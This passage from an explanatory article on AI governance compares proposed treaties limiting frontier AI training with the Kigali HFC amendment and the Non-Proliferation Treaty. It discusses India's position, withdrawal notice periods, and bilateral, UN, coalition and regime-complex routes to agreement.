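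A few days later, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that India believed in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He meant that countries should decide for themselves which models to develop and how to use them. On December 3, he said national capabilities and trusted partnerships had become crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

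None of this rules out a treaty. India also defended its freedom to develop during the HFC talks, then gave up some of it in exchange for a later phase-down schedule and a claim on the Multilateral Fund. But a right to choose which models to develop would conflict directly with a ban on training the most capable ones.

### What a later schedule would mean for AI

India's extra four years under the Kigali Amendment add some warming, but other countries' cuts still help. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence, by contrast, would threaten everyone no matter who built it or where. If they are right, a single country with a late enough deadline could defeat the purpose of a treaty limiting AI.

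Four years is also a long time in AI. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer would need only about 1/81 as much after four years. The treaty's research ban would slow that trend if it worked, but a country with a later deadline might also be exempt from the ban.

Data centers could also be built quickly. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest large frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data center would take a year. He therefore recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so that they can respond in time. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and would make a departing country give up its large chip clusters before leaving.

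India might need a later schedule less for AI than it did for HFCs. An early HFC baseline would have penalized India for having few air conditioners, whereas the draft treaty sets the same ceiling on training for every country. A country far below that ceiling could keep increasing its training until it reached the ceiling, without special terms.

But the ceiling would also preserve the leaders' advantage. American and Chinese companies could keep using models they had already trained above it, while Indian companies could never train their own equivalents. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. India could object to the ceiling for the same reason.

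Giving late developers more access would be a safer concession than giving them more time. They could get later dates for costly paperwork and inspections, but the ceiling would apply to everyone at once. The draft treaty mentions access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants suggested regional pools of chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

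These ideas could serve some of the purposes that the Multilateral Fund served for HFCs, but they might not satisfy a government that wants its own frontier models, as India may.

### Four proposed sequences

Scher and colleagues describe a path that begins with a joint declaration by the leaders of the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, banks or hospitals. Officials from the two countries would then set up secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other every year and announce large training runs in advance. The two countries would lead talks on limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps. Other countries could start making voluntary disclosures in the meantime.

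The two governments have taken a few steps of this kind, such as agreeing to set up an incident channel, but they have not promised to disclose training runs. Scher and colleagues call the path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The path also leads to a new treaty, not an amendment to an existing one. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Only the council could amend the treaty, and other countries could only make suggestions. Developing countries have as much say as donors in decisions about the Multilateral Fund, so many of them would probably resent such a council.

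Guterres would start at the UN. On November 23 he called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with common testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He asked them to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on common baselines for frontier systems.

The UN's main advantage is its membership. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. But his framework would not necessarily limit what anyone builds. He also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take it up. The United States rejects global governance of AI in principle, which makes a strong result within a year unlikely.

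French president Emmanuel Macron has started with a coalition. On November 9, leaders and companies signed the Paris Call, promising a common way of evaluating frontier models and faster sharing of warnings. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of the call, commits developers to build shutdown mechanisms into their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

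Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking a means of enforcement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Dutch government listed nine leaders and nine companies. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders, so support may have grown.

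Norway and Finland organized a related appeal in September, signed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The signatories included the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India.

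A coalition could have more influence than these texts suggest if its members set conditions for access to their markets. Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country. European rules on HFCs gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to prefer a common schedule, and access rules for AI could put similar pressure on American and Chinese developers. However, Europe could buy air conditioners elsewhere, while many countries fear losing access to the best AI models. Wilkinson and colleagues think this fear has already made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly.

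Klein and Patrick expect no single treaty or institution to govern AI. They propose a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies, none with authority over the others. Governments would extend the mandates of existing organizations where possible and create new ones where necessary. Separate bodies would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and deal with security threats. They cite climate policy as an example of a regime complex and include the Montreal Protocol in it.

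The approach lets work start without a treaty, and they think a treaty will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They also warn that governments can choose whichever forum suits them best. China and India did something like this when they insisted on dealing with HFCs under the climate treaties. With AI, the United States and China could each favor a different body and make little progress in either.

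| Sequence | Needed from Washington | Needed from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral first | Willingness to disclose training runs and later to limit its own companies | The same, with inspections that the United States trusts |
| UN first | Acceptance of some international oversight | Acceptance of independent checks on Chinese models, as well as UN talks |
| Coalition first | Nothing at first; later, no retaliation when other countries restrict access to their markets | The same |
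| Existing bodies | Consent in each body that takes on AI | The same, without setting up rival bodies to avoid unwelcome rules |

A coalition is the easiest option to start because it needs nothing from the US or Chinese government at first. It could develop the tests, definitions and reporting rules that a later treaty would need, and UN bodies could bring in countries outside the coalition. But neither the coalition nor the UN bodies could cap American and Chinese training runs without both governments' consent, so a bilateral understanding would be necessary at that point.

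Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of this will lead to binding limits without a crisis, such as an AI failure that freezes financial markets. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to new rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis to new rules for banks. They advise governments to draft treaty texts in advance, because responses to a crisis work best when institutions and expertise already exist.

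The HFC amendment shows that governments do not always need a disaster before they agree to limits, since they acted on projections of warming that HFCs had barely begun to cause. But the agreement was cheap and had little effect on military power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis by less than six years, may be a closer parallel for AI. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.
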